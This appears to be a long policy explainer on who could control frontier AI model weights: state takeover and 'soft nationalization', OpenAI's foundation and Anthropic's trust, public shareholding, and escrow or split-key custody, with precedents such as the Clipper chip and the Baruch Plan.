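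The takeover would also affect everyone using the models. Aschenbrenner expects the state to put security first and companies to develop civilian uses later, much as Boeing built bombers for the Air Force before using the technology in the 707 airliner. Unlike the bombers, AI models already have civilian users, including businesses that depend on them and whose payments help fund the next training run. If the government stopped the service, it would have to replace that money, and some customers would probably switch to Chinese open-weight models.

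The state could do less damage by taking only newer models, whose weights are on fewer servers, and leaving the models already on sale with the company. Customers would keep the models they had, but the gap between the public's models and the state's would widen over time.

### Safeguards inside the project

A government project would need its own ways to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven sets of safeguards for such a project, based partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, but takes no position on whether to create one.

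Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever they increased training by a set factor or a model showed any of a list of dangerous abilities. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a system US agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

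Even junior technical staff could halt a training run immediately if they suspected extreme danger. They might have to justify the halt to internal reviewers within an hour, and more senior people would have to approve each extension. Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power to stop the production line. The president could order a halt too, but only through a designated person on site, because the data center would have no connection to outside networks.

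A civilian board of technical experts, empowered by an act of Congress, would have final authority to let the project resume. The technical teams would have to present a safety case before and after pre-training, before any internal use, and before each expansion of a model's permissions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed. One precedent for choosing members is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, on which no party may hold more than three of the five seats. Unlike that board, which can only make recommendations, this one could stop the project. It would rule on technical safety and leave diplomatic and military strategy to others.

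Auditors would check whether the project followed its rules, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint, because people who want to proceed may underestimate it. Another division would plan for crises such as theft of the weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power. The remaining safeguards are research into how countries could verify limits on AI, and board-approved limits on how far AI could automate the project's own research.

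With a single project, no domestic competitor could gain by adopting weaker rules for pausing. But Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for much more advanced models, and concludes that pauses will probably be needed. A president who had created the project to beat China would therefore have to let a board stop it, perhaps for a long time. The safeguards depend heavily on the president's willingness to do so. The plan does not try to address the wider danger of concentrated power.

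### Soft nationalization

Cheng and Katzke expect full nationalization to come last, if it comes at all. In their model of soft nationalization, officials add controls step by step, using whichever policies seem sufficient for national security at the time. Cheng and Katzke group these policies into thirteen "levers", each with milder and more severe options.

| What the government controls | A milder lever | A more severe lever | A precedent for one of the levers |
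|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring of key data and incidents | Permanent officials inside the company | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |
| Management | Government advisers | Government choice of executives | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
| Projects | One-off contracts | A merger of key teams into a federal agency | Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on research above a threshold | The moratorium on gain-of-function research |
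| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A state agency as sole distributor | Federal management of uranium |
| Uses | Reports on use and misuse | State control of every use | Banks' reports of suspicious activity |
| Computing power | Reports on chips and clusters | State ownership of major clusters | Export controls on chips |
| Staff | Security clearances | Compulsory government employment | Travel limits in the Manhattan Project |
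| Research | Classification of some findings | State ownership of intellectual property | Secrecy around stealth aircraft |
| Cybersecurity | Reports of security incidents | Compulsory outside audits | Rules for defense contractors |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | A federal off switch | Circuit breakers on stock exchanges |
| Shares | A minority stake | A full buyout | Conrail, 1976 |
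| Profits | Limits on moving profits abroad | A cap on investors' returns | None given |

They give several reasons to expect full nationalization last. American officials generally believe that competition produces faster innovation, and some of the world's largest companies would fiercely resist a takeover. The government could also get most of what it wants with less trouble, for example by approving the developers' customers and placing officials inside the companies.

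These reasons are strong as long as the government regards AI as an important industry. They would matter much less if officials came to believe that a model could determine the outcome of a war or escape human control, because governments accept severe drawbacks in emergencies. The term "soft nationalization" also covers some ordinary policies, such as monitoring and oversight. In a discussion below their article, Cheng and Katzke accepted a reader's point that it is a poor name for these.

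Events in 2026 have fitted the prediction fairly well. The Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models. A June executive order then set up voluntary government access to new models before release. On 12 June, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals. The developers remained private throughout. But the government restricted a finished model while testing before release was still voluntary, rather than starting with the mildest measures and working upwards.

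The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) also expects control to grow in stages, from information about models, to conditions on their release, to classified work inside secure facilities. It considers an outright takeover plausible only if those measures fail or a crisis occurs. It names four possible triggers: a model with clearly dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learn of too late, military dependence on a private developer, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

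China's government has more power over its developers and therefore less need to seize them. It can already influence them through licensing, state purchasing and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review argues that a takeover could drive away the researchers and weaken the competition that made Chinese models good. So Beijing would probably tighten its existing controls first, and take ownership only if a developer became indispensable and impossible to manage.

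## Nonprofit boards, trusts and public shareholders

A nonprofit, a trust or the public can gain control of the weights through the right to choose an AI company's directors, while the weights stay on the company's servers and the same engineers run them. This costs far less than a state takeover and keeps the staff together. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried versions of it, so there is some evidence about how it works under pressure.

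If a company trains a model that would be very profitable but might be very dangerous, its shareholders lose money every month the model stays unreleased. Supporters of these structures argue that directors who own no shares, or who answer to the public, should find it easier to hold the model back or send it for more safety work. Sam Altman had a similar idea in 2015, when he emailed Elon Musk about a possible "Manhattan Project for AI". He suggested a structure in which "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit", according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring.

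Both OpenAI and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. This legal structure protects directors who choose caution but does little to make them cautious, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong. The power to appoint and remove directors matters more. OpenAI gave that power to a nonprofit, and Anthropic gave most of it to a trust.

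### OpenAI's charter and the removal of Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, under the charity's control, to raise money. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

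If OpenAI kept this promise, it would stop competing at the frontier and use its staff and chips to help a rival. But OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI, and the charter leaves the terms to case-by-case agreements. In early 2025 Altman expected AGI before the presidential term ends in January 2029. With the leading American companies only months apart, at least one rival had arguably met the charter's condition, or soon would. OpenAI could reply that no rival was clearly ahead of it, or that none was safe enough to deserve help. It has never invoked the promise. The charter was still on its website in June 2026, but the new principles it published that April omit the promise and put more weight on staying competitive, according to index.vn.

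The nonprofit's directors had used their strongest power much earlier, on 17 November 2023, when they dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and investors pressed for his return. He was reinstated four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

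The directors acted within their legal rights, but they lost because the staff could leave and build the next model elsewhere. Many employees also had a financial reason to want the old management back, since a sale of their shares was in preparation.

This is weaker evidence than it appears of how staff would respond to an order to withhold a model. An independent review found that the directors dismissed the chief executive because trust had broken down, not because they were concerned about safety. The directors also explained their decision badly. Researchers who had seen a model do something alarming might well support withholding it, and such an order would leave a popular chief executive in the job. Still, any later board would know that it needed the support of much of the staff.

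### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Investors wanted a more conventional company, and SoftBank had made part of a $40 billion investment conditional on a restructuring. But a charity cannot freely give away what it controls, so OpenAI could proceed only if the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it was based, did not object. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries were "all of humanity".

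Under pressure from both offices, OpenAI dropped the plan to remove the nonprofit. In a letter to California's attorney general that May, OpenAI (2025) defended a revised plan in which the nonprofit would control the new company and own a large part of it. The recapitalization, which exchanged old ownership rights for new shares, closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received a 26 percent stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

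According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation has special rights to appoint every director of the company and replace them at any time. Its control comes from these rights rather than the size of its stake, and the owners of the other 74 percent cannot appoint any directors.

The two attorneys general also obtained conditions on safety. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists that state's terms. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow a release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information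 as its directors. OpenAI must also tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance. California's agreement with OpenAI gives the committee the same power to halt a release.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, as chief executive, or a designated substitute then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can still stop the release, and the foundation could replace the company's directors if they resisted. This is an improvement on 2023 because the nonprofit can now block a model without dismissing anyone.

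The order might still never come, because most of the foundation's directors would have to overrule a company board they also sit on. When the restructuring closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, were on both boards. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Delaware required the foundation to have a second director without a seat on the company's board within a year, and Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board as that director in September 2026. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

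The foundation also has a financial interest. Its stake gains value when the company does, and it will receive additional shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If the committee halted an important release, the foundation would have less money for charity. Unlike ordinary shareholders, its directors would gain nothing personally from that money, but they would have to justify to themselves giving up billions of dollars that could pay for medical research.

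The power to halt a release, like release licensing, may not cover a company's use of a model in its own research. Delaware's terms let the committee oversee development and require safeguards, but the example they give is halting a release. Only a determined committee would read its general authority as a power to stop internal use as well.

Outsiders have few ways to enforce any of this. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money, sued, alleging that the company had betrayed its charitable purpose. He wanted Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, removed and the for-profit company dismantled. OpenAI and Microsoft might also have had to pay the foundation up to $150 billion (Michigan Public, 2026). On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims (Fortune, 2026). The verdict did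 not settle whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

That leaves the attorneys general as the main enforcers, and they can also loosen the conditions. One commentator told Fortune (2026) in June that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked them to do so.

### The AGI clause

Until October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit could also have withheld the most capable weights from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, while OpenAI went on using them. Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, and the nonprofit's board decided when AGI had arrived.

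A declaration that AGI had been achieved would have been hard to defend. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People can reasonably disagree about which humans and which work to count, or whether a system that does most jobs slowly and expensively qualifies. OpenAI also stood to gain commercially from an early declaration, and Microsoft from a late one.

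The October 2025 agreement gave an independent panel the final decision on whether AGI had been reached, and made less depend on that decision. Microsoft's rights to models and products now run to 2032 and include models built after AGI, so a declaration of AGI could no longer keep the weights from Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Some commercial terms also still depended on AGI.

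In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. Two months later they made OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and ended Microsoft's exclusivity. Willison (2026), a software developer, compared the statements and concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in force, as The Decoder also reported. The change removed a source of uncertainty for both companies. The clause was once a rare example of a contract term that would shift control of the weights when a model reached a certain level of ability, but it had already lost that effect in October 2025.

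Not For Private Gain compared the arrangements before and after OpenAI's restructuring. It found that the charter survived, including the promise to stop and assist, but that the nonprofit lost its right to govern any AGI that OpenAI built.

The current licence might also weaken the safety committee's power. The committee's authority covers OpenAI and its controlled affiliates, which do not include Microsoft. If the committee ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model that Microsoft was already hosting, Microsoft might be able to keep hosting it under its licence until 2032. That depends on contract terms that the companies have not published in full.

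### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic separated control from ownership through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds Class T stock, which earns nothing but carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original schedule, under which the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. The trust now elects four of seven. Anthropic says the trustees' independence lets them weigh the public's interests alongside those of its stockholders.

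Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. For the listing, it created new classes of shares, which divide income and votes among very different groups.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Together, 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
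| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose all three. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before the sale, confirms that new stock will not reduce the founders' 50.1 percent of the vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts each founder's holding at about 240 million ordinary shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company and the same votes. If most of the founders cannot agree, their votes are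 divided in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders. The founders lose this voting share once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days.

Ordinary investors therefore have almost no formal way to make Anthropic release a model. Google and Amazon together own more than a quarter of the company but have no general vote. If Anthropic decides not to release a model, its structure protects that decision from being overruled by these investors better than most companies' structures would, and the public listing did not weaken that protection.

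It is harder to establish who would make that decision. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. To have a model withheld, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and those directors would then have to win a vote and instruct the executives. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who studies AI companies, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring executives to refer a dangerous release to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were two directors chosen by the trust.

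Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trustees before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous analysis of that charter, loops (2026) infers that the notice gave the trust time to use its directors to prevent a transfer. The notice requirement is one of the few provisions at either company that deals directly with who gets a model.

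A majority of the seats does not guarantee a majority of the votes, either. One of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still vacant in early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The charter at the time let the chief executive, Amodei, break ties, so he could have cast the deciding vote on a disputed release unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust could have prevented this at any time by filling the seat.

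Shareholders have also had ways to change the trust. Under an earlier charter, one route required 85 percent of the voting power, according to Longterm Wiki. Fortune's June article described the power of a supermajority of investors to terminate the trust as a "kill switch". The September 2026 charter contained no such mechanism and required the trust's consent to convert its special stock into ordinary shares. loops therefore concluded that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

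In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to reverse the board's decision in 2023, while Anthropic's employees now have a formal vote on some of the protections in its structure. Outside investors cannot easily remove the trust, but employees might be able to if the founders agreed.

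This may be a sensible safeguard against trustees who act recklessly or serve an outside interest, but it works poorly if the founders want to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous, because the founders would then vote against the trustees. The founders also helped choose the first trustees. Existing trustees now choose new ones, after notifying a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five people.

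The trustees in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz considers them a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. They can understand a risk that someone explains to them, but they would depend heavily on Anthropic's own researchers for evidence about a new model, so they might not know enough to object until the company had already decided.

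Financial pressure could still affect all of them. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. It cannot meet these commitments for long without strong sales. For the next year or so, though, the listing makes delaying a model's release easier to afford. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, and about $70.7 billion of the commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. It could withhold one model for several months and still pay its suppliers, but it would have much more trouble withholding every better model for several years.

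The trust will matter more once the founders are gone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the trust's special share does not expire, and that once the founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors who serve staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms slow down an outsider's attempt to capture the board, but they could also delay shareholders in replacing directors who have become careless.

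### Giving the public shares

Trustees and foundation directors are supposed to act for the public, but the public does not choose them. Public shareholding would give the government, or a fund acting for citizens, part ownership of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders's 2026 bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on large AI companies, paid in stock. The public's shares would carry voting rights and board seats. OpenAI has reportedly offered a 5 percent stake.

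At a valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI's offer would be worth

0.05 × $852 billion = $42.6 billion,

or about $125 for each person in the United States. Half the company would be worth $426 billion, or about $1,250 each. The public would see this money only if OpenAI paid dividends or the government sold shares. A stake would, however, grow with the company, so it could become a useful way to share the gains if AI replaced a great deal of paid work.

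A 5 percent stake would give the government very little control over the weights. In an ordinary company, the other shareholders could outvote it by 19 to 1. It would have even less power at OpenAI, where only the foundation appoints directors. Microsoft owns more than five times as much, and its shares do not let it appoint any. A 5 percent holder could not block a release, dismiss the chief executive or demand a copy of the model. Anthropic has already put about 5 percent of its stock into its own Public Benefit Fund, in Class N shares, which have a claim on profits but no general vote. This is a good way to give money to the public, but it does not change who has control.

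A public fund might not gain control even with half the shares under the companies' present charters. If it held ordinary Class A stock in Anthropic, it could cast at most 49.9 percent of the general vote, however much it owned, and the trust would still elect most of the board. At OpenAI, the foundation would still choose every director. The votes and board seats in Sanders's bill therefore matter more for control than the 50 percent stake. To direct what happens to the weights, the public's representatives would need a board majority or a specific right of veto.

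Even a minority of public directors could be useful, because directors can normally see a company's internal records. They could learn of a dangerous model before its release and warn the government. If one fund owned half of every large AI company, it would have less reason to want any of them to race, because most sales lost by one company would go to another that the fund also partly owned. It could press all of them to slow down together, which a separate nonprofit for each company cannot do.

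The main objection to public shareholding is that the state would be regulating a company it partly owns. Suppose a safety agency blocked a model and this reduced OpenAI's value by 10 percent. A government with a 5 percent stake would lose about $4.3 billion, while one that owned half the company would lose $42.6 billion. In the second case, ministers or members of Congress who had already promised to spend that money would have a strong reason to pressure the agency. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest.

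This argument is much stronger against the Sanders bill than against OpenAI's offer. The US government already has a financial interest in successful companies because it takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax. Another 5 percent would not change its incentives much. Congress could reduce the conflict in a larger holding by giving the shares to an independent fund and forbidding the fund to contact regulators. But the fund would give the public control over the models only if it could vote its shares, and then somebody would have to appoint its directors. Sanders's approach would then face the same difficulty as the foundation and the trust, except that elected politicians would probably make the appointments.

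Neither proposal has put the public on a board. The Sanders bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it did pass, the companies' owners would probably challenge it under the constitutional rule on compensation. OpenAI's 5 percent is still a reported offer. When Anthropic listed in November, the trust and the general shareholder vote filled all seven seats on its board, leaving none for a public fund.

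## Escrow, split keys and international custody

Trustees, foundation directors and public shareholders can only give orders to a company that already has the weights. Escrow places the weights, or the keys that decrypt them, with a third party who releases them under agreed conditions. In the stricter designs, the developer cannot deploy its own model without that party's consent. If several governments hold the keys, none of them can deploy the model alone either.

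### From software escrow to locked models

Escrow is a familiar safeguard in business software. A customer that depends on a program worries that the supplier will go bankrupt or drop the product, so the supplier gives an independent agent the source code, which engineers need to maintain the program. *Source code escrow*, guidance from Virginia's state technology agency, VITA, says the code might be released to the customer if the supplier fails to meet its obligations, stops supporting the software or shows signs of financial trouble. VITA advises customers to check that the deposited code is complete and works, and says a customer may do well to pay the agent's fee itself, since a bankrupt supplier might not.

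The simplest form of escrow for AI would place a full copy of the weights with an agent, along with the architecture and the software needed to run them. The agent would release the copy if the developer collapsed or withdrew a model that hospitals or public agencies relied on. This could keep the service going, but it seems to have no prominent advocate for frontier models. It also creates another copy that could be stolen, and it leaves the developer free to do what it likes with the original.

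A second design leaves the weights in place and puts their decryption key in escrow. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training. Researchers could still train and test the model in a secured environment, but nobody could deploy it elsewhere until an oversight body approved it and issued the key. In software escrow, by contrast, the supplier's failure usually triggers the release. A lock doesn't stop a company from training a dangerous model, so the paper recommends combining it with limits on training.

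*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) uses part of the model itself as the key. Its method, ADALOC, selects a small set of the weights that matter most to performance and withholds them. Anyone who stole the rest would have a model that worked badly. But the analysis does not cover attackers who know how ADALOC selects those weights, and a serious thief would probably find out.

The third design divides the key among several holders, and release requires enough of them to agree. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions this as a more advanced option, and the research organisation Forethought has proposed a version for governments.

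### How to split a key

Secret sharing splits a key into parts, and a set number of holders must combine their parts to rebuild it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line

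*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* (mod 11),

where "mod 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The three holders receive *f*(1) = 10, *f*(2) = 2 and *f*(3) = 5. If the first two cooperate, they subtract their shares to get the slope: 2 − 10 = −8, which is the same as 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from *x* = 1 to *x* = 0 gives 10 − 3 = 7, the key.

The first holder knows only that the key and the slope add up to 10 modulo 11. Every possible key from 0 to 10 fits some slope, so one share reveals nothing about the key. Real systems use far larger numbers. To require *k* holders, they replace the line with a curve of degree *k* − 1.

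Some invented odds show the gain. Suppose a thief has a 10 percent chance of breaching any one holder, independently of the others. With two full copies, the thief needs only one of them, so the chance of theft is 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent. With 2-of-3 shares, the thief must breach at least two holders, and the chance is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent.

The table also includes a separate 10 percent chance that each holder loses what they were given. It assumes that the encrypted file itself is safe from loss but easy to steal.

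| Arrangement | Chance of theft | Chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 10% | 10% |
| Two full copies | 19% | 1% |
| Key split, any 2 of 3 needed | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Key split, all 3 needed | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring every holder to take part gives the best protection against theft, but then a single fire or resentful government can destroy the model. The figures also depend heavily on the holders' risks being independent. A 5 percent chance that a thief could breach all three holders at once, through a flaw in equipment they had all bought, would raise the risk of theft under the 2-of-3 scheme to about 7.7 percent.

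Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving part of the key to the model weights to each of nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They could decrypt the weights only if two-thirds of them (six) agreed. This is meant to stop the United States, which would host half of the project's computing power, from seizing the data centers once they had produced AGI. The leaders of all nine members would also have access to kill switches for the data centers.

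Under the voting rules, the United States would have 52 percent of the votes, and major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds, so none could pass without American consent. But if each member held one equal part of the key, six of the other eight could unlock the model without the United States. Requiring the American part plus any five others would prevent this, but it would also let the United States block every decryption. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished work and includes the split key only "if technically feasible".

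### What happens when the model runs

Encryption protects stored weights, but ordinary chips need them decrypted to run the model, so a commercial service that runs day and night keeps them decrypted all the time. Once the key holders have agreed to start the service, whoever operates the machines may be able to copy the weights. The developer might also have kept an unencrypted copy from before the deposit, in which case it could run the model without the key holders' agreement.

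Researchers have looked for ways to run a model without giving any one party all of it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses splitting the model so that each party holds different weights and all must take part in running it, and using cryptography to compute on data that stays encrypted. It classes both approaches as open problems and reports little earlier work on splitting models for this purpose. Computing on encrypted data is far slower than ordinary computing, which would matter a great deal for a large model with many users.

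Secure hardware is a more practical but partial answer. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer designed to be unreadable even to the machine's operator. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic put a model into an enclave, and the institute added confidential questions about biology. Neither could see the other's material, and each could approve or refuse every computation. Once the setup was complete, the evaluation took less than two hours.

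That was real joint control over the use of a model, but only in one short test between parties who wanted it to succeed. A transformative model would need the same protection across thousands of chips. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, most secure-enclave systems still run on general-purpose processors, and most hardware does not yet have built-in governance controls. The operator of an enclave also keeps the machine in its own building and has plenty of time to attack it.

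### Proof of retention

A depositor may want to know that the custodian still has the weights. A 2026 proposal called proof of retention would let a developer show that it still has a retired model's weights without giving anyone a copy. Its immediate purpose was to support commitments such as Anthropic's November 2025 promise to preserve the weights of its released models for at least as long as the company exists.

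The developer registers a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short number that would change if the file did. It then regularly publishes a proof that it still holds a matching file. In one common method, the checker names random blocks of the file and the holder replies with a short value that it can calculate only from those blocks. If the holder had lost 1 percent of the blocks, a check of 460 random ones would detect the loss about 99 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 0.99. Designers can make the proof reveal nothing about the contents.

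Storage is also cheap. The proposal estimates that keeping a model of several terabytes for thirty years, with backups, would cost about $10,000. However, a developer could register the fingerprint of a file of zeros and preserve that file instead, so an auditor would have to confirm at the start that the fingerprint belonged to the real model.

Proving possession of a frontier model's weights is safer than depositing a full copy with an agent, because it creates no new target for thieves. But it gives outsiders no control, since the developer can prove every month that it has the weights and still refuse to let anyone use them. The proof also cannot establish that nobody else has them.

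### The Clipper chip

The US government tried to build a national key-escrow system for telephone calls. It announced the plan in April 1993 and adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994. Phones with a Clipper chip would encrypt calls strongly enough to defeat eavesdroppers, but the government could decrypt those calls for an authorised wiretap.

*Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994) describes a careful design that split each chip's key into two parts, both of which were needed to rebuild it. One part went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other to the Treasury. Police who recorded an encrypted call would use a special device to read the chip's identity number, then present that number and proof of legal authority to both agencies. Officers from each agency would bring their part of the key to the device, which would combine the parts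 and decrypt the call. The police had to erase the key when the wiretap authorisation ended. Smid managed the program and Denning had reviewed it for the government, so they were hardly neutral, but they also reported a flaw found by the researcher Matt Blaze. A computer could try fake versions of the data that identified the chip until the receiving device accepted one, which took about 42 minutes, too slow for a phone call but possibly fast enough for email.

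Jarvis and Martin conclude in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that Clipper failed mainly because industry feared losing foreign customers. They interviewed about a dozen people involved in the dispute and tested three other explanations: the spread of free encryption software, court cases against export controls on encryption, and deadlock in Congress. Microsoft and its allies argued that nobody abroad would buy products to which the US government held the keys. A trade group had already counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market in 1993, compared with 133 American ones.

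The administration tried to save the policy in 1996 by letting trusted private companies hold the keys. In 1997 the OECD declined to support key escrow in a policy paper, and the European Commission rejected it outright. The United States abandoned the policy around the end of that year. Some interviewees disagreed about the cause. A former NSA official thought the court rulings had mattered most. Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer when Clipper began, said nobody had looked very closely at industry's claim about foreign sales. He suggested the keys to products sold in Turkey, for example, could have stayed in Turkey.

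Clipper's two key holders were both part of the executive branch. Splitting the key protected it against one corrupt official or one burglary but could not reassure anyone who distrusted the government as a whole. The design was also partly secret, because the NSA had classified the encryption algorithm to prevent others from building versions without escrow. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) says that the parties to an ordinary escrow can see all the terms and that the agents have established legal duties.

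An escrow for frontier weights would be easier to introduce in one respect, since it would need the cooperation of a few developers rather than millions of phone buyers. But foreign customers could have a similar objection. A business in Germany might hesitate to depend on a model that American officials could lock, especially if a slightly weaker Chinese open-weight model were free. Putting some of the key holders abroad would ease that concern and give Washington less control.

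### International custodians

The most ambitious precedent for handing a dangerous technology to an international body is the Baruch Plan of 1946. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mining. It would license and inspect all other atomic activities, and no country could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

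The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first and detailed controls later. It also refused to give up its veto. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto blocked it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The United States and China would have the same quarrel over who gives up what first. It might be even harder to settle, because a country that handed its weights to an international custodian could secretly keep a copy, which it couldn't do with plutonium.

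A more modest kind of nuclear custody exists. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. The storage site received its first delivery in 2019 and can hold up to 90 tonnes. A country can buy from the reserve if its usual supply has failed, it cannot find another, and the IAEA has no unresolved questions about its nuclear material. This backup supply gives countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants, which could also make material for bombs.

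An AI version could promise access to frontier models to countries that agreed not to train them. Forethought's plan includes a similar offer, giving non-members in good standing restricted access to the project's models and a share of the profits. The custodian would have to keep the weights and run the model for these countries, because weights are not used up as reactor fuel is, and a government that received them in an emergency would still have them afterwards.

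Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes reaching joint custody through four institutions. Each country would first regulate training runs above a set amount of computation. An International AI Agency would then monitor whether those rules worked, and a Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to countries without approved rules. Finally, the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together and eventually absorb the remaining projects.

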